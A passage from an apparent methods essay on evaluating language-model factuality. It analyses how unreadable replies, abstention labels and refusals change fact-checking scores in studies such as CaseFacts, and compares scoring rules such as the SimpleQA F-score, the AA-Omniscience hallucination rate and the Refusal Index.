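Opus did far worse with retrieved passages than with none. Usmanova and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the bottleneck, because the same model did well with gold evidence. The label definitions may also have contributed. The prompts they print for their Llama models define every label by what the evidence establishes. If the Opus prompt did the same, "not enough information" was the correct label whenever the search returned irrelevant text, even if the model could have identified the claim as false from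 its training. With no text to judge, it may have relied on its training instead.

Wen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they replaced the right passage with one from an unrelated question. On PubmedQA, Flan-T5 never abstained without a passage, but it abstained on about 92% of questions when given an irrelevant one. GPT-4o abstained on 40% of the answerable SQuAD2 questions without a passage and on all of them with an irrelevant one. On BioASQ, however, irrelevant passages never made any of the models abstain, and GPT-3.5 shifted strongly towards answering "no".

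In Setiawan's experiment, the small models answered 79.3% of questions on average when given gold passages, and about 1% or fewer when given only irrelevant ones. When one passage had been edited to support a wrong answer, they answered 41.6%.

Models seem to abstain more reliably when they are given a passage that clearly doesn't answer the question than when they are given no passage. The closed-book prompt in CaseFacts included no passage, so tests with irrelevant passages would probably overstate how often a model abstains on it.

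### Whether an "unsure" label takes up the non-answers

Earlier studies that offered models such a label, including PhantomFill, found that some models used it often and others hardly at all. To explain the CaseFacts results, the label would have to turn replies that would otherwise have been unreadable into readable ones.

DeVerna and colleagues tested 15 models on political fact-checking and allowed the answer "Not Enough Information". Only six of the models gave malformed replies, and 675 of these came from the smallest, Llama-3.2-3B. The researchers ran every model with and without summaries of professional fact-checks, but they do not say how many of the malformed replies occurred without the summaries. Llama-3.2-3B judged about 12,300 claims without summaries and the same claims three more times with them. Even if all 675 malformed replies came from the run without summaries, only 5.5%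 of the replies in that run would have been malformed. For Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which had the next most malformed replies, the same calculation gives at most 4.1%.

Deka and Singh (2026), in *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts*, report similarly low rates of invalid labels for 1,752 biomedical claims that models had to label as supported, contradicted or unaddressed. Without retrieval, Qwen3.5-27B returned a valid label 99.8% of the time, even though its verdicts were poor (macro-F1 of 0.45). The best run with retrieval, by the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, had 99.9% valid labels. Deka and Singh selected both runs for their accuracy, and they mention that some larger systems failed because they drifted from the required layout or used invalid labels.

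These low failure rates could arise because an "unsure" label prevents unreadable replies or because these models seldom break any format. Neither study repeated the test without the label, so we cannot tell how much the label helped.

If models express doubt through the "not enough information" label, they should use it more when they have no evidence. Llama-3.1-70B seems to have done the opposite in the main tests by Usmanova and colleagues. On SciFact, its F1 score for that label was 0.13 when it saw only the claim and 0.53 when it also saw retrieved passages. The three labels are about equally common in SciFact, so a model that gave every claim this label would score about 0.5. A score of 0.13 means that the model either rarely chose the label, which is more likely, or chose it almost entirely for the wrong claims.

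On ClimateFEVER, the same model labelled more than 85% of claims as refuted when it had no evidence, although fewer than 20% were. It gave wrong verdicts in the correct format when it could have said that it lacked the information. A model like this would have few format failures with or without an "unsure" label, and its low failure rate would not be evidence of what it knows.

The wording of the abstention label also affects how often models abstain. Wen and colleagues replaced "Unanswerable" with "Maybe" in prompts without a passage. On PubmedQA, Vicuna's abstention rate fell from 89.5% to 9.0%, while GPT-3.5's fell only from 77.7% to 70.9%. An evaluator who offered a label that a model rarely uses could wrongly conclude that the model was not uncertain.

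### The question, the form or the model

Wen and colleagues also tested how much the answer form contributes. Their usual prompts told models to answer yes/no questions only with the permitted words. A second version dropped that instruction but kept the one to answer "Unanswerable" when unsure. The table shows how often four models abstained on yes/no questions when given no passage, with and then without the yes/no instruction.

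| Model | PubmedQA | BioASQ | QASPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | 0.0% → 84.0% | 0.0% → 80.0% | 0.0% → 92.8% |
| Llama 2 | 30.3% → 50.3% | 2.8% → 55.7% | 0.5% → 21.6% |
| Vicuna | 89.5% → 83.3% | 10.7% → 54.2% | 28.4% → 8.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 77.7% → 48.1% | 36.4% → 29.3% | 97.8% → 43.1% |

Deleting one instruction took Flan-T5 from never abstaining to abstaining on at least 80% of the questions. The original PubmedQA prompt had even listed "Unanswerable" as one of three permitted answers. The questions and the model's knowledge stayed the same, so its earlier answers can't have meant that it was sure. GPT-3.5, however, abstained less on all three datasets when the answer format was looser. The format clearly affects how readily a model expresses doubt, but the direction of the effect can differ between models.

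Malformed output depends more clearly on the model. On the same political claims, DeVerna and colleagues counted 675 malformed replies from the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, 61 from the 11-billion model and 6 from the 90-billion model. All the standard models did badly from memory, with macro-F1 scores of roughly 0.1 to 0.3, so they all lacked knowledge. Yet the number of malformed replies differed by a factor of more than 100 within one family. This is further evidence that ordinary faults explain much of the difference between models.

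How often a model abstains depends strongly on the question. When the passages were removed, GPT-3.5 stopped answering 75.7% of the QASPER questions, which concern particular research papers, but only 36.4% of the BioASQ questions, which concern general biomedical facts. Wen and colleagues read samples of the answers GPT-3.5 still gave, and about 90% of those on BioASQ were correct, so the model usually had the knowledge it needed.

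The sampled QASPER answers are more relevant to CaseFacts. In about half of them, GPT-3.5 answered a question containing an expression such as "they" or "this study", which nobody could interpret without the paper. The closed-book prompt in CaseFacts similarly asked about "the case" without naming it. A missing name evidently doesn't always stop a model from answering. But GPT-3.5 abstained on most QASPER questions, and missing context may have stopped it from answering many of them.

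CaseFacts can't separate the three influences because its closed-book run used one prompt and very probably one model. It produced 6,455 readable replies and 4,016 unreadable ones, so the difference came from either the claims or the random choice of tokens.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A better test would vary three things independently: whether the model receives the case summary, whether the prompt names the case, and whether the labels include "unsure". This gives eight combinations, and each model would judge the same claims in all of them.

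Even when the model receives the summary, the wording should stay as close as possible to the closed-book prompt in CaseFacts, except that the instruction to use internal knowledge would have to become something like "use what you know about the case and any summary below". This matters because the original comparison changed both the evidence and the wording. If the closed-book wording caused the failures, they should now appear with the summary as well. Putta and colleagues' strange JSON template should also stay, at least at first, since correcting it might remove the fault being studied.

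The published benchmark supplies most of the material. It links each claim to the cases behind it, so an evaluator could add the case name and fetch the summary from Oyez. It also contains false claims, which the original run lacked. Claims labelled "overruled" are best left out, because the right verdict on them is ambiguous.

With 500 claims, the margin of error on a failure rate of 38% is about four percentage points, small enough to detect the differences that matter. The models should include Gemma 3 27B, to check that the original result replicates, and a model known to refuse in prose, such as Claude Haiku 4.5. They should also include one that often breaks formats, one that almost never does, and a current frontier model, to see whether the problem still exists. Five models, eight combinations and two runs of each prompt would produce 40,000 replies, about four times as many as the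 original closed-book run.

Running each prompt twice would show whether failure depends on the claim. Suppose 38% of replies fail in each run. If every claim has the same chance of failing, about 14% of claims will fail both times (0.38 × 0.38 ≈ 0.14). If the claim alone determines the outcome, the same 38% will fail both times. A result in between would show how much failure depends on the claim.

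### What each explanation predicts

The explanations overlap when stated loosely, so they need to be stated strictly. In the hesitation view, lack of knowledge is enough to make a model break the format, whatever labels it has. In the missing-label view, an uncertain model breaks the format only because no permitted label expresses uncertainty. In the ordinary-fault view, the model or the wording causes the failures, and uncertainty plays no part.

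The table gives the predicted rate of unreadable replies for a model that behaves like the one in CaseFacts. The first two rows each cover two combinations because naming the case should make little difference when the model has the summary.

| Summary | Case | "Unsure" label | Hesitation | Missing label | Ordinary fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given | Named or unnamed | Not offered | Almost none | Almost none | High |
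| Given | Named or unnamed | Offered | Almost none | Almost none | High |
| Withheld | Unnamed | Not offered | High | High | High |
| Withheld | Unnamed | Offered | High | Almost none, with many "unsure" verdicts | High |
| Withheld | Named | Not offered | Low for cases the model knows, high for others | Low for cases the model knows, high for others | High |
| Withheld | Named | Offered | Low for cases the model knows, high for others | Almost none, with "unsure" verdicts mainly on unfamiliar cases | High |

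The ordinary-fault view and the other two lead to different predictions when the model has the summary. If failures disappear with the summary present despite the closed-book wording, neither the wording nor the model's general unreliability can be the whole cause. The predictions of the other two views differ when the summary is missing and the prompt offers "unsure". Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B uses an abstention option when it has one, which gives some reason to expect fewer failures in that case.

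A fall in the failure rate would not quite confirm the missing-label view, because the model might also use the extra label for claims it would otherwise have judged. An evaluator can check this by tracking individual claims. Suppose 190 of the 500 claims fail without the label, and the model calls 200 claims "unsure" when the label is available. If the label has replaced the failures, nearly all of the 190 should be among the 200. If the model uses the label regardless of which claims failed before, only about 76 of the 190 should be, since 200 is 40% of 500.

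Naming the case in the prompt helps show whether a model fails because it does not know the law or because it cannot tell which decision is meant. If failures fall sharply for both well-known and obscure cases, the model probably knew the law but could not identify the decision. If they fall only for well-known cases, the remaining failures are more likely to reflect gaps in what the model learned. To sort the cases, the evaluator could ask each model in a separate prompt what the named case decided, and compare the answer with the summary.

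Even so, the rates alone would make one plausible fault, the invented label "not consistent", look like evidence for the missing-label view. Such failures would disappear when the model had the summary, and many would when it could answer "unsure", as that view predicts. But the remedy would be to state both original labels clearly in the instructions, without adding a third.

The evaluator should publish every failed reply and note whether it reached the length limit. Two people who don't know which prompt produced each reply could then sort the failures into refusals, requests for the name of the case, invented labels and broken JSON. If most of Gemma's failures were requests for the name, for example, the 38% would reflect the prompt more than the model's knowledge of the law.

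## How unreadable answers change a factuality score

Until somebody reads and sorts the failed replies, anyone computing a single score has to decide how to count them. The usual choices are to drop them or count them as wrong, and the two can give very different scores for the same replies. In CaseFacts, the choice determines whether the model seems to accept more claims with evidence or without it.

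### The highest and lowest possible accuracy

Suppose a test has 1,000 claims. The parser reads 620 verdicts, and 500 of them are right. Coverage, r, is 0.62, and accuracy among the readable verdicts, a, is 500 ÷ 620, or about 81%. Nobody knows how the model would have judged the other 380 claims. If it would have got them all wrong, its accuracy over all 1,000 claims is 50%. If it would have got them all right, it is 88%. In general:

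lowest possible accuracy = r × a

highest possible accuracy = r × a + (1 − r)

The gap between the two is 1 − r, the share of unreadable replies. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) traces this approach to 1989 work by the economist Charles Manski. The approach makes no assumption about why data are missing, so its conclusions are very credible, but the range can be too wide to be useful.

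These limits apply to how often the model would have been right if every reply had contained a verdict. An evaluator may instead want to know how often the system delivered a correct, readable verdict. That rate is exactly r × a, with format failures counted as failures. *JMed48k* similarly counts refusals and unreadable replies as wrong, because a licensing exam measures correct answers and a model shouldn't be able to raise its score by declining the hard questions.

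### When it is safe to drop failures

Let b be the accuracy the model would have had on the claims with unreadable replies. Then:

true accuracy = r × a + (1 − r) × b

Dropping the failures gives a score of a, which differs from the true accuracy by:

a − true accuracy = (1 − r) × (a − b)

If there are any failures, this is zero only when a equals b, so that the model would have done equally well on the claims it failed to answer readably. In the example above, if b were 50%, the true accuracy would be 69%, and dropping the failures would overstate it by about 12 points.

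The cause of the format failures therefore affects the score. If brackets go missing at random, a and b should be about equal. If the model breaks the format when it doesn't know the answer, b is probably lower than a, and dropping the failures makes the model look more knowledgeable than it is.

Evaluators can't observe b directly, but they can check whether failures are more common in some conditions than in others. *AMEL* (2026) studied how earlier messages affect a model's yes/no judgments. Of its 84,088 replies, 7.09% were unreadable, and the rate differed between experimental conditions by far more than chance would explain. The researcher then filled in the missing answers in the ways that would most help or most hurt the main result. The effect kept its direction, but its size depended on how the answers were filled in.

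When failures are rare, the choice matters much less. In *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026), a study of housing recommendations, one model's failure rate ranged from 2.37% to 4.74% depending on what the prompt revealed about the user's identity. Despite this unevenness, the worst-case limits on one of the model's main results were close together, at 37.8% and 41.0%. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* excludes unreadable replies on the grounds that they reflect real problems with the model, not with the parser. That seems a better reason to count them as wrong than to exclude them, but failures were so rare that counting them would change the scores very little.

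Statistical corrections can also miss the problem. In *MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of how well models judge their own abilities, 28% of the results in one set of experiments were missing because calls to the models failed. An intervention reduced a measure of failure by 72.9% when the researchers dropped the missing results, and by 55.5% when they counted them as incorrect. Giving more weight to results that resembled the missing ones produced 72.9% again. This weighting can correct only for differences that the researchers recorded, which don't include whether the model would have been right. Under a moderate assumption about how the missing results might differ, the estimated reduction ranged from 12.3% to 77.8%.

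### CaseFacts under different rules

The table gives the share of claims judged consistent in the closed-book run for each way of handling the failures. With evidence, the share was 85.8%.

| Treatment of the failures | Judged consistent without evidence | Difference from the run with evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as not consistent | 57.0% (5,964 of 10,471) | −28.9 points |
| Dropped | 92.4% (5,964 of 6,455) | +6.6 points |
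| Counted as consistent | 95.3% (9,980 of 10,471) | +9.5 points |

Putta and colleagues report the first figure because they calculate every percentage from all 10,471 claims. By that figure, the model accepts far fewer claims without evidence than with it. If the failed replies are dropped, it accepts a larger share without evidence. The two runs would have accepted the same number of claims if about 75% of the failed replies (3,023 of 4,016) had meant "consistent".

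The better rule depends on why the replies failed. The model was instructed not to answer "consistent" when it was unsure, so if the failures were expressions of doubt, it is fair to count them as "not consistent". If they were random slips in writing JSON, it is better to drop them. Without the failed replies, it is unclear which rule is right, and the direction of the difference is unknown.

These percentages don't measure accuracy, because some of the claims were defective and the published totals don't show how each run judged each claim. The totals do limit how much the runs could have disagreed. Disagreement would be greatest if all 1,484 claims that the model rejected with evidence were judged consistent without it. The runs would then agree on 4,480 of the 5,964 "consistent" closed-book verdicts and none of the 491 "inconsistent" ones. The two runs therefore agreed on at least 69%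 of the readable closed-book verdicts, and possibly on all of them.

### An accuracy based on 175 of 717 claims

*Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (Aarnes and Setty, 2026) reports a more extreme case. Aarnes and Setty tested whether models detect altered numbers in claims, such as an unemployment rate of 3.5% changed to "six percent". They compared Qwen3-8B with a version they had trained further on such changes. The models had to return a JSON object containing either true or false.

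One test used 717 false Spanish claims, made by altering true ones. The original model gave unreadable replies to 75.6% of them. It was right on 129 of the 175 it answered readably, an accuracy of 73.71%. Counting the unreadable replies as errors lowers this to 17.99%.

Missing evidence can't explain these failures, because the models received gold evidence throughout. For the Spanish claims, this was the full text of fact-checking articles. A model can evidently break the format far more often than in CaseFacts even with the evidence it needs.

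The true value could be higher than both of Aarnes and Setty's figures, although they write that it lies between them. If the model would have been right on all 542 unreadable claims, its accuracy would be (129 + 542) ÷ 717, or 93.6%. The true value is at most 73.71% only if the model would have done no better on the unreadable claims than on the readable ones.

This assumption has some support. Unreadable replies were most common on claims that had been true before they were altered, where the model was least accurate, and least common on claims that had been false from the start, where it was right 97% of the time. But this compares different kinds of claim, so it doesn't show that, among the 717, the model gave unreadable replies to the ones it would have got wrong.

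Another of their experiments is a counterexample. They gave the same model 6,175 English claims with a prompt that included worked examples of mismatched numbers. A strict parser rejected 3,599 of the replies, and accuracy on the rest was 85.68%. A more lenient parser found a valid verdict in 96.8% of the rejected replies, which raised accuracy on all readable replies to 90.17%. These figures imply that about 93% of the recovered verdicts were correct, so the model did better on these replies than on the ones the strict parser accepted. Counting the 115 replies that remained unreadable as wrong still gives 88.5%, compared with 85.68% from dropping all the strict parser's failures and 35.7% from counting them all as wrong.

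Recovering the rejected replies raised accuracy from 72.2% to 78.5% on true claims that had been altered to make them false, like the 717 Spanish claims, but lowered it from 79.1% to 71.5% on true claims that stayed true after rewording. The 73.71% on the Spanish test could therefore be too low, but these results don't establish that it is, because the prompt and language were different.

Their main conclusion doesn't depend on the assumption. The further-trained model had no unreadable replies and was right on 97.1% of the Spanish claims, above the original model's highest possible score. The result is less clear for numerical claims from AVeriTeC.

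| Test | Original model, failures dropped | Original model, lowest and highest possible | Further-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish claims made false | 73.7% | 18.0% to 93.6% | 97.1% |
| AVeriTeC claims | 95.3% | 59.6% to 97.1% | 93.2% |

The original model looks better on AVeriTeC if its unreadable answers are dropped, and much worse if they count as errors. Aarnes and Setty also compared the models on the 469 claims that both answered readably, and found no significant difference. They conclude that the extra training improved coverage on this dataset but not accuracy. This is reasonable, though the paired comparison leaves out the 281 claims for which the original model gave no readable answer.

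Dropping unreadable replies can also change the mix of claims being scored. The 717 altered claims made up 4.4% of the whole Spanish test but only 1.9% of the original model's readable replies. As a result, the claims that were hardest for the model had less than half their proper weight in its overall score of 96.4%.

### Treating failures as ties

Some scores hide format failures even when nobody explicitly decides to drop them. In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) trained models to judge computer programs. They measured how often a model picked the only fully correct program from a list of two to five. They also used Kendall's tau, which compares the model's ranking of the programs with the true ranking. It is 1 for a perfect order, 0 for an uninformative one and −1 for a reversed one.

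One small model gave a readable answer only 43% of the time. The first measure counted unreadable answers as wrong, and the model averaged about 21%, below the 32% expected from guessing. But on the hardest set of programs, it had a higher ranking score than the models of the same size trained with the other two methods. To produce a ranking, the model judged the programs two at a time, and each program's score was its number of wins. An unreadable judgment gave neither program a win, which could leave them tied.

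An unreadable answer can raise a model's ranking score. Suppose the true order of three programs is A, B, C. The model correctly ranks A above B and A above C, but its comparison of B with C is unreadable. B and C then tie with no wins, and the version of tau used here, which adjusts for ties, is 2 ÷ √(3 × 2), or 0.82. If the model had guessed between B and C, it would have scored 1 when right and 0.33 when wrong, for an average of 0.67, which is lower than its score with the unreadable answer. Venkatkrishna and colleagues attribute the small model's high ranking scores to its unreadable answers.

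### Filling in a neutral answer

A failed reply can also receive the score of a neutral guess. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) asked models for the probability that a hidden yes/no state was true, given several reports about it. The prompt stated the prior, which is the probability before considering any reports, and the researchers used it in place of a failed answer. This treats a failure as if the model had learned nothing from the reports.

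Counting unreadable answers as neutral made almost no difference in the study, because only 11 of the 57,600 answers from the four main models were unreadable. Leaving out the affected cases changed one of the two main results from 0.259 to 0.258 and the other by even less. With thousands of unreadable answers, the choice of a neutral answer would matter. If half of those in CaseFacts counted as "consistent", the closed-book share would be 76.1%. Readers could mistake that figure for a measurement, but it depends heavily on the assumed half.

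### Reporting four outcomes

Reporting the outcomes separately avoids choosing a single rule. Ahmed, Dunaev and colleagues (2026), in *Parsed, Plausible, Wrong*, trained small models to convert pizza orders into a form that software could process. They classified every reply as correct, readable but wrong, unreadable, or refused. They call readable but wrong replies silent errors, because the software would accept the order and the customer would get the wrong pizza. After an unreadable reply or a refusal, the software can at least ask again.

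These are the results for one model with three output formats.

| Format | Correct | Silent error | Unreadable | Refused | Correct if failures and refusals are dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 81.6% | 14.9% | 0.3% | 3.2% | 84.6% |
| Short symbols | 79.7% | 8.3% | 6.7% | 5.4% | 90.6% |
| Plain words | 87.5% | 4.5% | 4.6% | 3.4% | 95.1% |

JSON produced slightly more correct orders than the short symbols but almost twice as many silent errors. The better format depends on whether repeating an order is worse than delivering the wrong one. Fact-checking involves a similar choice, since a person can review a claim that has no verdict but may never notice a wrong verdict. Some factual benchmarks grade abstentions as "not attempted" rather than as wrong.

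### What to state with a score

An evaluator should publish the number of claims, readable verdicts and correct verdicts for each condition and each correct label, so that anyone can calculate the score under a different rule. For the altered Spanish claims, these numbers are 717, 175 and 129. The evaluator should also report the highest and lowest possible accuracy alongside the main score, and state the assumption behind any narrower range, such as that the model would have done no better on the unreadable claims. A margin of error doesn't replace these bounds, because it covers only chance variation among replies that the parser could read. For the 175 readable replies, it would be about 6.5 percentage points either way.

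The causes of failure also need separate counts. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of models on Australian clinical policy, could not score 38 of its 7,952 results and gives the cause of each. Most came from a faulty test item, six were unreadable replies, three were timeouts and one was a rejected request. Two of the unreadable replies contained two JSON objects, the second correcting the first, so a different parsing rule could have extracted a verdict. The researchers also show that counting failures as wrong would lower Claude Fable 5's main score from 82.2% to 81.0%.

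CaseFacts did not rerun the unreadable replies, because it treated them as real model behaviour. Other evaluators may prefer to retry, as a working system often would, but they should then report how many attempts they allowed and how many replies failed the first time. Otherwise, a model that needs three attempts to produce a readable verdict will appear to have the same coverage as a model that needs one. Evaluators should fix the retry rule, the parser and the treatment of failures before anyone sees the scores, because when coverage is as low as in CaseFacts, a different choice can reverse the result.

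## Measuring what a model knows without retrieval

Evaluators measuring what a model has learned can avoid part of this problem with a different test. Some benchmarks have a grade for non-answers, so a refusal in prose can be scored like any other reply. Other methods use the model's internal probabilities or activations instead of a written verdict. Either approach can prevent format failures, but evaluators still have to decide how much credit to give a model for declining.

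### Grades for declining

Lin, Hilton and Evans released TruthfulQA in 2021 to test whether models repeat popular misconceptions. They counted an answer as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so a model that replied "no comment" to every question would have been 100% truthful. They therefore also judged whether each answer was informative, and reported how many answers were both truthful and informative.

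SimpleQA, which OpenAI researchers released in 2024, consists of short factual questions with a single right answer. A grader marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The benchmark's F-score combines the share of all questions that the model answered correctly with the share it got right among those it attempted. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, write it as:

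F-score = 2c ÷ (2 − r)

Here c is the share of all questions answered correctly and r is the share refused. Unlike TruthfulQA's truthfulness score, the F-score is zero for a model that always refuses. But it also rewards some guesses that are probably wrong. The F-score equals twice the number of correct answers divided by the sum of the number of questions and the number of attempts. An extra guess adds one to the denominator and, on average, twice its chance of being right to the numerator, so guessing raises the score on average when that chance is more than half the current F-score. For example, a model with an F-score of 0.5 gains on average from any guess that is more than 25% likely to be right.

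Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched a test of factual recall called AA-Omniscience in November 2025. The company argued that rewarding correct answers without penalising wrong ones encourages models to attempt every question (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The test's net score is in effect the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Declining to answer doesn't change the score, so a guess raises the expected score only if it is more likely to be right than wrong.

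### What a hallucination rate of 59% means

Artificial Analysis also reports how often a model guesses when it can't give the correct answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page defines this *hallucination rate* as:

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

In November 2026 the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The formula leaves out questions the model got right, so fewer than 59% of all its answers were false. If Astra had answered 65% of the questions correctly, for example, the rate would apply to the other 35%, and about 21% of all its answers would have been wrong.

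The October results in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) include enough figures to calculate the share of each type of reply for three models. Opus's accuracy in this table follows from its net score and hallucination rate, and the next two columns follow from the definitions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly correct | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
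| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 48 |

Argon and Opus have almost the same net score because Opus gave about 17 more correct answers per hundred questions than Argon, but also about 15 more wrong ones. These scores don't show which model has learned more facts, because Argon declined or only partly answered half of the questions and might have got some of them right if it had tried. Its accuracy of 48% is closer to a minimum for what it knows. Opus's 65% probably includes some lucky guesses, although guessing succeeds much less often on open questions than on a choice between two verdicts.

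A model's hallucination rate can rise when it answers more questions correctly, because the rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions it answered wrongly or declined. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and 10 wrongly, and declines 40. Its rate is 10 ÷ 50, or 20%. If it then answers one of the declined questions correctly, its rate rises to 10 ÷ 49, or 20.4%. The rate is therefore misleading without the accuracy beside it.

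The next table compares how the measures treat a model that will not answer.

| Measure | Result for a model that always declines | When an extra guess improves the result, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Plain accuracy | 0%, the worst possible | Whenever it has any chance of being right |
| TruthfulQA, truthful answers only | 100%, the best possible | Never |
| SimpleQA F-score | 0, the worst possible | When its chance of being right is more than half the current score |
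| AA-Omniscience net score | 0, the middle of the scale | When it is more likely right than wrong |
| AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | 0%, the best possible | Never |

Scores on these measures can change a lot within a few months. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51% on the first version of AA-Omniscience, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the dataset. It removed questions that had become too easy or were public, revised ambiguous ones and added new ones, so older scores are not directly comparable. On the new version, GPT-6 Astra's rate was 50%, and GPT-6.2 Astra's was nine points higher.

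The current version has 3,000 questions, allows no tools and takes free-text answers, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* guide. A model can therefore write "I do not have enough information" without breaking any format. A closed-book check of claims could use the same method, with a grader instead of a strict parser. The grader would have to distinguish refusals from truncated or garbled replies, because counting a malfunction as a refusal would make the model look cautious.

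### Knowing when to refuse

A model can have a low hallucination rate because it recognises the questions it would get wrong, or just because it refuses a lot. Pan and colleagues designed the *Refusal Index* to measure only that recognition. It is the rank correlation, across questions, between the probability that a model refuses a question and the probability that it would answer wrongly. An index of 1 means that the model is always more likely to refuse the questions it is more likely to get wrong, while 0 means that its refusals are unrelated to its errors.

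Measuring those probabilities directly would take many runs of every question. Pan and colleagues estimate the index from two:

1. They ask every question and let the model refuse.
2. They ask the refused questions again, with a prompt that requires an answer, and grade the results.
3. They sort the questions into four groups, according to whether the model refused at first and whether its eventual answer was right.
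4. They find the correlation that best fits the sizes of the groups.

For the last step, they treat each question as having two hidden scores, one for how strongly it invites refusal and one for how strongly it invites error. Across all the questions, each score follows a bell curve. The model refuses when the first score passes a cut-off and errs when the second passes another. The overall rates of refusal and error fix the two cut-offs, which leaves the correlation between the scores, ρ, as the only unknown. A standard formula converts it to a rank correlation:

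Refusal Index = (6 ÷ π) × arcsin(ρ ÷ 2)

Suppose a model refuses 300 of 600 questions, and its final answers are wrong on 300 of the 600. If it refused at random, its final answers would be wrong on about 150 of the refused questions. If they are wrong on 200 of them, ρ is 0.5 and the index is 0.48. The table compares this model with one that has the same knowledge and index but refuses less often.

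| | Cautious model | Bold model |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 300 of 600 | 120 of 600 |
| Wrong when made to answer the refused questions | 200 of 300 | 94 of 120 |
| Right among the questions first answered | 200 of 300 (67%) | 274 of 480 (57%) |
| SimpleQA F-score | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Refusal Index | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The cautious model scores higher on attempted questions alone and the bold model scores higher on the F-score, although the two are equally good at telling which questions to refuse.

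Pan and colleagues tested whether real models behave this way by varying the system prompt to make them more or less willing to answer SimpleQA questions. For five open models, they report the normalised change in each measure between the run with the fewest refusals and the run with the most. The F-score fell by 0.54 on average, while the Refusal Index rose by only 0.07. However, rises in the index in three models partly cancelled falls in two. Ignoring direction, the index changed by about 0.18 on average, a third of the change in the F-score. The index changed most, by 0.42, in Gemma 3 12B, a smaller relative of the model that probably produced the failures in CaseFacts.

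Across 16 models, Pan and colleagues found that a model's family predicted its ability to refuse the right questions better than any other factor they examined, including size. High accuracy did not guarantee reliable refusals.

The second run estimates how well the model would have done on the questions it declined, which the bounds for missing verdicts can't do. But it works only if the model answers when told to. If the model kept refusing, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did with Usman's strict form, the second run would be as incomplete as the first.

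An evaluator could also apply the index to format failures by treating each one as a refusal and using a second prompt to get a verdict on the same claim. The index would be near zero if brackets went missing at random, and clearly positive if the model broke the format mainly on claims it could not judge. The finished CaseFacts benchmark would suit this test better than the original closed-book run, which had no deliberately false claims.

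### Reading the first token

The evaluator can also use first-token scoring, which needs no written answer. The prompt ends where the verdict should begin, and a program reads the probability the model gives to each permitted label as the next token. The program divides those probabilities by their total, as constrained decoding does, and records the label with the higher probability. Every claim gets a verdict because there is no reply to parse. Rae and colleagues used label probabilities this way to test Gopher on FEVER.

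A chat model's most likely first token may not be a label. Suppose the prompt offers "A" for consistent and "B" for inconsistent, and the model gives "I" a probability of 0.90, "A" 0.03 and "B" 0.01. Dividing each label's probability by the sum of the two gives "A" 0.75 and "B" 0.25, and the program records a fairly confident "consistent". If the model had written its reply, it would probably have begun with "I" and might have continued "do not have enough information", so the method records a verdict where the model would likely have declined to give one.

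In *"My Answer is C"*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared models' first-token choices with the text the models went on to write. For some models of that time, the two differed on more than 60% of questions. The disagreement was worst in models trained heavily on conversation or safety, and it remained when the prompt told the model to begin with the letter of its answer. Those rates may not hold for current models, but the same cause applies to any model that tends to open with something other than a label. Gopher was less prone to the problem because it was not a chat model and the 15 solved examples in its prompt showed that a label came next.

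In a format like the one in CaseFacts, the label comes after the explanation, which makes the label's probability harder to read. The evaluator can fill in the start of the object and skip the explanation, but this removes any reasoning that might have helped the model. Otherwise, the evaluator must let the model write the explanation first, and the model may then break the format.

The total probability of the permitted labels before the division indicates how likely the model was to use the format at all, and checking it takes no extra work. In the example the total is 0.04, which strongly suggests that a user would not have seen the recorded verdict.

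### Models that return only probabilities

Since September 2026, several companies have offered *decision models*, which return a probability for each option the user supplies in advance instead of writing a reply. *To Make, or to Buy* (Parikh, 2026) describes one such model, TypeSafe's Jev, which can give a single probability that a statement is true, an output well suited to fact-checking.

A number near 0.5 can't tell the evaluator whether the model knows nothing about the claim or knows of good reasons on both sides. An "I don't know" option gives the model somewhere to put the first kind of doubt, and Artificial Analysis includes one in its knowledge test for decision models. Its Decision Score for each question is:

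score = 50 × (1 + c − (p − c)²)

Here p is the probability of the model's chosen answer, and c is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer with a probability of 0.9 scores 99.5, and a wrong one scores 9.5. At 0.4, the scores are 82 and 42. Any probability that the model puts on "I don't know" lowers p, which reduces both the penalty for a wrong answer and the reward for a right one. On average, a model scores highest when p equals its real chance of being right.

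The wording of that option could affect the results, as the wording of the abstention label did for Wen and colleagues. Artificial Analysis (2026) now rotates ten phrasings of "I don't know", so its results depend less on any single phrase.

A higher score need not mean more knowledge, even with a careful scoring rule. In December, Artificial Analysis' *SubQ Snap 1.3 scores 77 on the Decision Index v2.1* (2026) reported that one model's score had risen on a set of very hard multiple-choice questions while its accuracy fell from 9% to 2%. The model attempted 22% of the questions, down from 50%. Those figures imply that its wrong answers fell from 41% of all questions to 20%. They also imply that it was right on about 9% of its attempts, down from 18%, so its score did not rise because it chose its questions better. The new version may still be safer for a user who would act on a wrong answer,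 but a score that measured stored facts would have fallen.

### Answers from a list of known names

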